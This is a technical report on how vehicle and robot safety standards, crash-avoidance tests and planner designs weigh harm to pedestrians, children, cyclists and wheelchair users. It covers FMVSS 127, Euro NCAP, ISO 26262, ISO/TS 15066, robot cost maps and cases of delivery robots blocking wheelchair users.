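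Caution based on place and time avoids both problems. A car can slow down near a playground, or near a school at drop-off time, without estimating anyone's age. It can also leave more room for any small or unpredictable person, including some wheelchair users and short adults. This is less precise, and it won't protect a child on an ordinary street at an unusual hour, where the car has to rely on detecting small people well.

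The audit needs labels for age, sex, skin tone and disability. This is compatible with a ban on using such characteristics while driving, because annotators can add the labels to test recordings and the developer can keep them out of the software that runs in the car. A company that refuses to record age for the sake of equal treatment cannot find out whether its cars detect children as reliably as adults.

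## What safety standards require for vulnerable road users

None of the main standards and laws sets numerical harm weights for a planner, such as how many times worse it is to hit a pedestrian than a parked car. Some require a test result, such as stopping for a dummy from 60 km/h. Others require a process for finding and reducing hazards, or impose a general duty, such as driving at least as safely as a careful person.

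### The US emergency braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the current text in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), covers vehicles up to 4,536 kg and makes no exception for automated ones. The system must brake for another vehicle at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h.

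The track tests cover a narrower range of speeds, and NHTSA can choose any speed within that range for each test. A car fails if it touches the target even once, because the text doesn't provide for repeat runs.

In the hardest pedestrian test, a child dummy emerges from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h, a walking pace, while the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h. The dummy takes 1.6 seconds to cover the distance, at least 2.2 metres, from the edge of the parked cars to the middle of the test car's path. At 50 km/h the car travels 22 metres in that time, and it needs about 18 metres to stop with the braking figures used earlier (7 m/s² after 0.3 seconds). If the child ran at 3 m/s, the same car could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 22 km/h or less.

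FMVSS 127 also limits unnecessary automatic braking. In two tests, the car drives at 80 km/h, once over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and once between two parked cars. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking to what the driver applies. The plate is the closest the rule comes to testing for debris, so a system that brakes hard for every carrier bag could still pass.

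The rule's start date is in dispute. In November 2024 NHTSA granted parts of several petitions to change the rule. By April 2026 litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure whether it would take effect and in what form, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Large manufacturers have to comply from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving this to 1 September 2031, although the change sounds final in the title of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, so 2029 is still the legal date as of early December 2026.

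NHTSA proposed the delay because the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for data on needless braking and the dangers it creates. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found the delay especially hard to understand when the government is also speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking too.

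That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a robotaxi with lidar may detect people in the dark far better than an ordinary car with a camera and radar. The test results are a better argument against the delay. If current systems often fail to stop for pedestrians at night, going two more years without a binding standard lets manufacturers keep selling cars with that fault. NHTSA could best defend the delay with evidence that rushed systems brake needlessly often enough to injure people, but it has only just asked for that evidence.

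### Euro NCAP's tests

Euro NCAP, a European body that awards new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, tests how cars respond to a wider range of road users. No law requires a car to earn stars, but manufacturers use them in advertising. EU law separately requires emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists, and the requirement has applied to every new car since July 2026.

The table compares the main tests in FMVSS 127 with those in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The speeds are those at which the car must brake without the driver's help.

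| Target | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h, day and dark | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h, day | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h, day and dark | No test |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 km/h, day and dark | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Adult crossing a side road as the car turns into it | No test | 10–25 km/h, day |
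| Cyclist crossing the road | No test | 10–60 km/h, day |
| Cyclist riding ahead | No test | 20–60 km/h, day |
| Stationary motorcyclist | No test | 10–50 km/h, day |
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h, day | 10–50 km/h, day |
| To pass | No contact | Full points for no contact, usually with part credit for a slower impact |

The US rule, FMVSS 127, has no test with a cyclist or motorcyclist, so a manufacturer could meet it with a system that never brakes for a bicycle. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, asked NHTSA to add tests with both while the rule was still a proposal, according to its *Automatic emergency braking rule for new vehicles will help save lives*.

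In Euro NCAP testing, the manufacturer predicts the result for each combination of speed and impact point, and the laboratory checks a random sample. The basic child scenario gets three checks by day and three at night. A car that is predicted to stop every time but randomly hits the child dummy in one run out of ten has a 53% chance of passing all six. If it fails a check, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes that check if it succeeds in both. These repeats raise the chance of passing all six to 89%. The checks are good at exposing a system that can't handle a scenario at all, but they can easily miss one that fails occasionally.

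### The priorities built into the tests

Neither set of tests includes a forced choice between two harms, such as hitting a cyclist or hitting a pole, so a car could pass with almost any weights in its planner. The tests can still influence how much effort developers put into protecting each kind of road user.

FMVSS 127 requires automatic braking for pedestrians at speeds up to 73 km/h and for vehicles at speeds up to 145 km/h. The pedestrian limit is just above 68 km/h, the speed at which a pedestrian's chance of dying in a collision reaches 50% on Monfort and Mueller's figures. The limit is probably lower for pedestrians because a person is harder to detect from far away than a car. But a developer who treated the rule as a full specification would stop working on pedestrian detection at the speeds where a failure does the most harm.

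Of the 60 points in Euro NCAP's frontal collision tests, 24 are for avoiding cars and 36 are for avoiding people without a vehicle body around them (16 for motorcyclists, 10 for pedestrians and 10 for cyclists). Cars earn 2.4 times as many points as pedestrians, although hitting a pedestrian was about 5 times as harmful as hitting a car in the earlier comparison. The points aren't harm weights, because they also reflect how many kinds of collision the protocol covers. They still create an incentive, and a team with time for one improvement may gain more stars by working on avoiding cars.

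The crash avoidance stage has 100 points, including these 60, and each star level requires a minimum score in every stage, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Within a stage, points for avoiding cars can make up for points lost on pedestrians. The main safeguard against this is that a car gets no points for frontal collisions unless it at least warns or brakes for a crossing adult from 10 km/h, by day and at night.

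The credit for slower impacts is the closest either set of tests comes to measuring severity. In a test from 60 km/h, a car gets 75% of the points if it hits the target at up to 10 km/h, 50% at up to 20 km/h, and 25% at up to 30 km/h. The scale is the same whether the target is a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car. On the injury curves used earlier, an average adult hit by an ordinary car at 20 km/h has an 8% chance of serious injury, while an occupant of either car in a car-to-car collision at that speed has less than a 2% chance. A scale based on injury would deduct more for hitting the pedestrian.

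### Which people the dummies represent

The dummies in the US tests represent a man of average size and a child aged 6 or 7. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) specifies black hair, a black top, blue legs, black feet and a skin colour taken from an international standard. The head has no eyes, nose, mouth or ears. The legs move in step with the dummy's forward motion, and the dummy's radar reflection must resemble that of a person the same size.

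A black top is a reasonable choice for the night tests because it is harder to see than a pale one. Crossing dummies face the way they are moving, so they appear side-on to the car, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed more people in that view. But the crossing dummies always walk or run. Those detectors also often missed people standing with their legs together, and the tests include that posture only as an adult in the lane with their back to the car, not as a person at the kerb.

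Neither set of tests includes a wheelchair, a walking frame, a cane or a person lying in the road. Euro NCAP uses adult and child dummies built to the same international standard as the US ones, along with dummies of an adult cyclist and a motorcyclist. A developer could tune a detector to these few dummies without improving its detection of people who look different from them.

Euro NCAP tries to prevent this with "robustness layers", which are variations on the basic tests. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes one in which the adult crosses at 8 km/h instead of 5. Another covers targets of the same type with a different colour, shape or accessories. For that one, the manufacturer submits data from real driving and the laboratory runs no test. Appearance is only one of the robustness layers for pedestrians, which together are worth 1 of the 60 points.

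Euro NCAP has done more to represent different people inside the car than outside it. Euro NCAP says that from 2026 its frontal crash tests consider a wider range of drivers and passengers, including older people and children. It could do the same for people outside the car by adding a wheelchair user and an older adult with a walking frame to the crossing tests.

### Rating a missed pedestrian under ISO 26262

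ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard, and the rating determines how rigorously they have to design and check the parts involved. The standard doesn't set a required test result. Engineers might, for example, rate the hazard created when a memory fault makes a driverless car's software drop a pedestrian from its list of objects while the car is travelling at 60 km/h on an unlit road.

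The first rating is severity, from S0 for no injury to S3 for injuries that the person may not survive. Guidance in an annex links these classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale. A hazard is S2 if the chance of an injury of grade 3 or above exceeds 10%, and S3 if the chance of grade 5 or 6 exceeds 10%. At 60 km/h, the pedestrian's chance of death is between 10% and 50% according to Monfort and Mueller's figures, which makes the hazard S3 if death is used as a proxy for grades 5 and 6.

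The second rating is exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time, E3 covers 1% to 10%, and E2 covers less than 1%. For example, if the car spent 3% of its driving time approaching pedestrians on dark roads, that situation would be rated E3.

The third is controllability, or whether the people involved could still prevent the harm. The rating is C3 if fewer than 90% of them could do so, C2 if between 90% and 99% could, and C1 if at least 99% could. A driverless car has no driver to brake, and few pedestrians would jump clear in time, so the rating here is C3.

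A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The result is the same as adding up the three numbers:

Total of 7 = ASIL A, 8 = B, 9 = C, 10 = D
Missed pedestrian: 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so ASIL C

Hazards with a total below 7 need only ordinary quality management. If the car worked mainly at night in a busy district, exposure would rise to E4 and the level to D. If it instead had an attentive driver and 95% of drivers would brake in time, controllability would fall to C2 and the level to B.

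Repeating the exercise for other objects with the same speed, exposure and controllability shows how the standard ranks them. The injury figures come from the curves used earlier.

| Object the software drops | Chance of serious injury | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 59% | S3 | ASIL C |
| Fixed pole | 18% | S2 | ASIL B |
| Stationary car | 4% | S1 | ASIL A |

This ranking is sensible and based entirely on injury, but it doesn't show how many times worse one harm is than another. The standard comes closest to such a ratio in its targets for random hardware failures, which are one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D and one in 10 million hours for both C and B, so the pedestrian and the pole get the same target. The severity classes also don't depend on the number of victims, so a fault that could kill one person gets the same rating as one that could kill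 ten.

The finished car usually doesn't keep the ranking. If one program detects pedestrians, poles and cars, engineers normally build all of it to the highest level that any of its hazards requires. The planner never uses the rating when it chooses a path.

The exposure step is the easiest to manipulate. An engineer might estimate that "a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road in the rain" accounts for less than 1% of driving time, which would lower the level from C to B. Dividing night driving into enough separate situations could make each look rare. The standard warns against this, and a reviewer should check how finely the engineers divided the situations before accepting a low rating.

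### Missed pedestrians when nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as memory faults, but it doesn't cover a detector that works as designed and still fails to detect a person in a dark coat. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers that hazard. The Tempe crash falls largely under ISO 21448 because Uber's software mostly behaved as designed.

Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions, such as glare or unusual clothing, that trigger a dangerous response. They then improve the system or restrict where it operates, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of. The manufacturer chooses the criterion for acceptable risk and has to justify it.

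A criterion based on the average pedestrian can hide a large gap between groups. If 1 pedestrian in 20 is a child and the detector misses children twice as often as adults, the overall miss rate is only 5% higher than if it missed children at the adult rate. ISO 21448 gives developers good reason to investigate such a gap, because a pedestrian's small size is a condition that triggers failures, but it doesn't require separate results for children, older people or wheelchair users.

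IEEE 2846, also from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that an automated vehicle's safety model has to include, such as how fast a pedestrian might move or change direction. Whoever applies the standard chooses the values, so two manufacturers could follow it and still pass the same parked cars at different speeds, one at 75 km/h and the other at 10 km/h, as in the earlier example of the hidden pedestrian.

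UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an autonomous product is acceptably safe. It lists many things to consider so that developers don't overlook a hazard. It doesn't set a minimum level of performance or cover the ethics of the product's decisions. A safety case could include the harm weights and an audit of miss rates by group, and an assessor could object if either were left out. The manufacturer would still choose the weights.

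### General duties in EU, UN and UK rules

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting a rule for how to weigh harm. When there is a risk of collision, the vehicle must reduce the risk to its occupants and other road users, and its strategy should consider how vulnerable each of them is. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the vehicle may not weigh people by personal characteristics or give those outside it lower priority than its occupants. The regulation permits, and arguably encourages, giving more weight to a cyclist than to a belted driver, but it doesn't specify how much more.

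The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to compare how reliably their vehicles detect different groups. The EU's AI Act makes developers of many high-risk systems examine their training data for bias, but most of its requirements don't apply directly to vehicles that go through EU type approval. The European Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

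The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules, known as WP.29, planned to vote in June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems. Its approach is to audit the manufacturer's safety management, assess a safety case, test the vehicle and monitor it in use. The central requirement is that the system must not expose its users or other road users to unreasonable risk. The approach does not set weights for balancing a pedestrian's risk against a passenger's, so what counts as "unreasonable" in that balance is open to argument.

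In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. A careful driver gives a child more room than a traffic cone, so a vehicle that treated them alike would be hard to defend under this test. But the test gives little guidance on how many times more weight the child should get, since careful drivers don't calculate ratios, or on cases where a computer could do much better than a person. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

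Britain has come nearest to requiring a check for unequal treatment. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that companies submit an equality impact assessment with their safety case. This assessment could include miss rates by age, skin tone and disability. The Act doesn't require one, but ministers could add the requirement through regulations.

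### Leaving the weights to manufacturers or disclosing them

In 2016, NHTSA's first policy on automated vehicles asked manufacturers to explain how their cars would resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and obeying the law. The agency wanted them to develop these methods openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. Its revised guidance in 2017 dropped ethics from the list of topics for companies to cover. UL 4600 and IEEE 2846 also leave such choices to the developer. Germany's ethics commission, by contrast, wanted the principles behind a car's programming to be public and open to independent review.

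Regulators have good technical reasons not to prescribe a ratio. The pedestrian's disadvantage changes with speed and vehicle height, so a fixed legal ratio, such as 5 to 1, would be wrong for most collisions. A harm weight also means little without the rest of the cost function, and developers of a monolithic network have no such weight to report. Testing the car's behavior avoids these problems and leaves developers free to find better designs.

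Manufacturers have their own reasons to keep their weights secret. A published table would help competitors, and a lawyer could read it out in court after a fatal crash. A company that had to publish its weights might choose ones that sound good instead of ones that prevent the most injuries.

One argument for disclosure is that pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk without having bought the car or agreed to its settings. Crash records are a slow way to learn how a car treats them, because serious collisions are rare and each has many causes. Legal bans are also hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can check compliance, and a regulator can't tell from a few crashes whether a planner ranks the car's occupants first. Because Waymo didn't explain its "damage score", outsiders couldn't judge whether its repair after the Phoenix collision had fixed the underlying problem.

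Disclosing how a car behaves would address most of the technical objections. A manufacturer could report the speed and clearance at which its car passes a cone, a parked car, a cyclist, an adult and a child in the same simulated street, along with its miss rate for each group of people. These figures would be comparable across all designs, including a monolithic network, and would show an unsuitable weight whatever its source. Euro NCAP already has manufacturers predict their results for hundreds of test conditions and then checks a sample, so the method is workable.

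Regulators would still need confidential access to any weights, because a limited set of scenarios can miss rare conflicts, such as one between a cyclist and the car's passengers. That access would let them check compliance with a ban on favouring occupants without revealing the design to competitors. Confidential access wouldn't satisfy people who think the public should decide how a car distributes risk, but they could at least debate the published behaviour.

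## Setting harm limits for robots that work around people

Automated cars are meant to avoid any contact with people. A factory robot that passes parts to a worker moves much more slowly, and the two will occasionally touch. Standards for these robots therefore allow contact but limit the force and pressure on each part of the body. Robots that travel through homes, warehouses and streets mostly rely on keeping their distance, which can vary with the type of object nearby.

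### Limits based on pain

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets its limits at the point where contact starts to hurt, as *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains. This is far stricter than the Munich planner's threshold of serious injury. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the limits draw on earlier German workplace recommendations and on a study at the University of Mainz. The Mainz researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force and pressure, except on the face, skull and forehead.

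A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* gives the limits for the face as 65 newtons (about the weight of a 6.6 kg object) and 110 newtons per square centimetre. A broad surface reaches the force limit first, but an edge that touches only 0.25 cm² of skin reaches the pressure limit at 27.5 newtons. Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, but this holds only while pressure is the tighter limit. On the face, force is the tighter limit above about 0.6 cm², so a larger area no longer raises the permitted speed.

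Limits measured on healthy adults may not protect everyone. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 healthy men in their twenties and excluded people with diabetes, metal implants or abnormal sensation. Pain thresholds varied widely even in this narrow group. In the sheltered-workshop study, researchers placed a robot arm beside people with disabilities and judged it safe because its estimated collision force, 31 newtons, was less than half the limit for the face. That margin is reasonable, but the Mainz data can't show whether it is enough for somebody with fragile bones or skin.

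### From a pain limit to a permitted speed

When a robot hits a hand, the tissue compresses like a spring until the hand and the robot are moving at the same speed. The force peaks at that moment. Setting the energy stored in the tissue equal to the most it can absorb without pain gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. Zanella and colleagues put this at 5.5 kg for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with no tool or load.

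Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for the body. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 for a brief impact:

μ = 1 / (1/0.6 + 1/5.5) = 0.54 kg
v = 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000) = 1.39 m/s

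The table shows the same calculation for other body regions. The last column assumes the body part is trapped against something solid and can't move away, so the force limit does not double.

| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit if free to move (m/s) | Speed limit if trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
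| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The robot is allowed to move fastest near a free hand because the hand is light and the impact knocks it away. A hand pinned to a workbench can't move away. Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for lowering the force limit for a pinned hand but still calculating the speed limit as if the hand could move. For the Panda, that calculation would permit 0.69 m/s, about three times the figure in the table.

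A robot that can't tell which body part it might hit has to assume it will hit the face, so it must work at 0.15 m/s even when only a hand is within reach. Better sensing could let it move about nine times faster in that case without exceeding the pain limit.

These limits differ from a harm weight because no amount of saved time justifies exceeding them and the speed formula doesn't include the probability of contact. A robot that touches a worker once a year therefore has the same speed limit as one that does so every hour.

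### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated ISO/TS 15066 in 2025. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new texts. The pain limits are unchanged and remain in an informative annex, so they are guidance and not strictly binding. But the main text refers to them and now requires whoever installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures. It also requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face.

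The installer must also state the limits, contact areas and effective masses in the instruction handbook, so that a factory buying the robot can learn how hard the robot may hit a worker.

The revised standard covers only industrial settings. Hartmann and colleagues list consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public among its exclusions, so the standard does not cover a delivery robot on a pavement.

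### Cost maps for mobile robots

A mobile robot usually divides its surroundings into a grid and gives each cell a cost that rises near obstacles. The planner then looks for the route with the lowest total of distance and cost. Amani, Behesthi and Akhavian (2025), in *Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning*, use this formula:

Cost of a step = length + γ × (λ₁e^(−d₁) + … + λₙe^(−dₙ))

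Here d is the distance to each obstacle, λ is how strongly the robot avoids it, and γ sets how much avoidance matters relative to route length. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1 for a box and 10 for a person, with distances in metres. Passing the box at 1 metre then adds the same penalty as passing the person at 3.3 metres. Because the penalty falls exponentially with distance, a tenfold weight always adds 2.3 metres to the distance that gives the same penalty, so designers should check the resulting clearances as well as the weights.

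In this system, the language model GPT-4o-mini reads a message about the site and rates the danger of each object class from 0 to 1. It does this 16 times, and the software scales λ by an average skewed towards the higher ratings. On a simulated construction site, the shortest route was 65 units long and came within 0.5 units of an obstacle. When the message described the site as very busy, the robot took an 88-unit route and stayed at least 7.5 units from every obstacle. When the message described it as very empty, the robot took a 71-unit route and stayed at least 4.3 units away.

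The robot's caution then depends on whether the message is true. In another test, the robot received a message that the plumbing team had finished its shift and left, and it again came within 0.5 units of an obstacle. If one plumber had stayed behind to tidy up, the message would have made the robot less cautious near a person. A safer design would let messages increase clearances but never reduce them below a fixed minimum wherever people might be.

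Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give each class of object a fixed clearance in *CoSMO*. Their robot uses the widest clearance among an object's plausible labels, like the conformal planner with a 4-metre clearance for people. But it can also learn new labels as it moves, with help from a larger model. They tested it on 2,195 simulated searches for objects in scanned buildings, mostly homes. A run ended when the robot entered an object's clearance zone, even if it touched nothing.

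| How the robot set clearances | Entered a clearance zone | Found every target |
|---|---|---|
| No clearance by class | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| By the most probable label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 m around every object | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Widest among plausible labels (CoSMO) | 9.8% | 13.8% |

Giving every object the widest clearance was slightly safer than CoSMO, but it blocked doorways and corridors, so the robot completed far fewer searches. This is a version of the freezing problem. In a smaller test of 330 runs, the robot got stuck 44% of the time when five object classes had clearances of 0.2 to 0.5 metres, and 57% of the time when all 21 had 0.5 metres.

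The experiment doesn't show how well CoSMO protects people. Wang and colleagues introduce the idea with a robot that stays well away from a moving person and passes close to a sofa, but the simulated hazards were tables, cabinets, chests of drawers, showers and televisions. CoSMO also gives an object no extra clearance when none of the labels it has learned seems plausible, so unrecognised objects get the least caution, as in Tempe, although the robot still avoids driving into them.

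In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the most probable label was correct 58% of the time, while the set of plausible labels contained the correct one 91% of the time. The robot still entered a clearance zone in 5 trials and reached its target in 14.

### Predicting collisions and counting false alarms

A robot can also run a separate program that warns when its navigation is about to fail. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) trained such a program to predict failures about five seconds ahead. Straying from the path had a weight of 1, a near miss 5 and a collision 25.

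The study compared three ways of weighting the training examples. Class balancing corrects only for how rarely failures happen. Fixed weighting also uses the three costs, so an example that precedes a collision counts 51 times as much as an uneventful one. Adaptive weighting raises the weights further when the robot is moving fast, is close to an obstacle or has unreliable sensor readings.

| Weighting | Collision examples recognised (recall) | False alarms, as a share of safe examples |
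|---|---|---|
| Class balancing | 0.850 | 23.5% |
| Fixed | 0.966 | 41.3% |
| Adaptive | 0.984 | 79.9% |

All of these results come from simulation, and contacts were rare. The main run of 2,000 episodes had none, so Ferzana added 600 episodes with weaker obstacle avoidance, of which 108 ended in contact. These contacts made up only 0.06% of the simulated time. The obstacles were plain circles, and the penalty for a collision was 25 regardless of what the circle represented.

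Ferzana's totals for missed failures leave out false alarms. Including them gives rough break-even points, using the same threshold rule as for uncertain labels. On the scale where straying from the path counts as 1, fixed weighting is better than class balancing if a false alarm counts as less than about 0.8, and adaptive weighting is better than fixed only if it counts as less than about 0.3.

The adaptive program was also only slightly more accurate. When Ferzana set both programs to give the same share of false alarms in the main run, fixed weighting caught 98.4% of the serious failures (all near misses in that run) and adaptive weighting caught 98.6%. Most of the adaptive program's advantage came from raising the alarm more often. Ferzana considers fixed weighting more practical for most robots, which seems right, because a robot that stopped at every adaptive alarm would be stationary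 most of the time.

### When stopping blocks someone's way

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy street in Pittsburgh while a Starship delivery robot sat stopped on the kerb ramp on the far side. In an account published by NCDJ, a US centre for disability journalism, Ackerman describes being stuck in the road as the traffic light turned green, then squeezing up onto the pavement in a panic. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* reports that the University of Pittsburgh paused testing of the robots, which apparently waited on the ramp to cross the street.

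The robot touched nobody, so it would have met every force and pressure limit in ISO/TS 15066. A planner that treats standing still as harmless would also have scored its behaviour as perfect. Suppose instead that the planner counts the danger to the person it is blocking (illustrative probabilities and severities):

Stay on the ramp: 0.001 chance that a car hits the wheelchair user × 0.3 = 0.0003
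Back away slowly: 0.01 chance of bumping somebody × 0.0001 = 0.000001

The expected harm from backing away is one three-hundredth as large. The robot can make this comparison only if its software recognises that it is blocking somebody, which may be difficult. A simpler solution is to mark kerb ramps on the map with a high penalty for waiting there, so that the robot waits beside the ramp whether or not it has detected a wheelchair.

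Other people have described similar encounters. Girma (2020), who travels with a guide dog, wrote that a robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. In West Hollywood in 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot and a man on a mobility scooter collided. The man, who has cerebral palsy, said the robot blocked him wherever he moved and then cut across the pavement in front of him (Disability Scoop, *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, 2025). The company said its robot "came to a full stop after attempting to cede the right of way" (Inside Edition, *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash*, 2025). The accounts differ on who was at fault, but even by the company's account, stopping did not resolve the conflict.

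There is little systematic evidence on how often this happens. Policy Options describes a five-day study on a university campus in Arizona in 2021 that recorded 40 dangerous near misses between pedestrians and delivery robots, most of them the robots' fault. This justifies larger studies, but data from one campus is not enough to estimate the rate on city pavements or for wheelchair users.

Requiring larger clearances can make it harder for people to get past a robot. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a robot 0.6 metres wide and a wheelchair 0.7 metres wide have 0.2 metres to spare (illustrative widths). If the robot must stay half a metre from people, it can't pass, so it stops, and the wheelchair user has to squeeze past it or turn back. The robot should instead reverse to a driveway or a wider stretch and wait there. Before it enters the narrow stretch, it has to check that it has somewhere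 to retreat to.

The Pittsburgh robot would pass a test that counted only collisions, so an operator can also time how long a robot blocks the way when a wheelchair user approaches it at a kerb ramp, in a doorway and on a narrow pavement.
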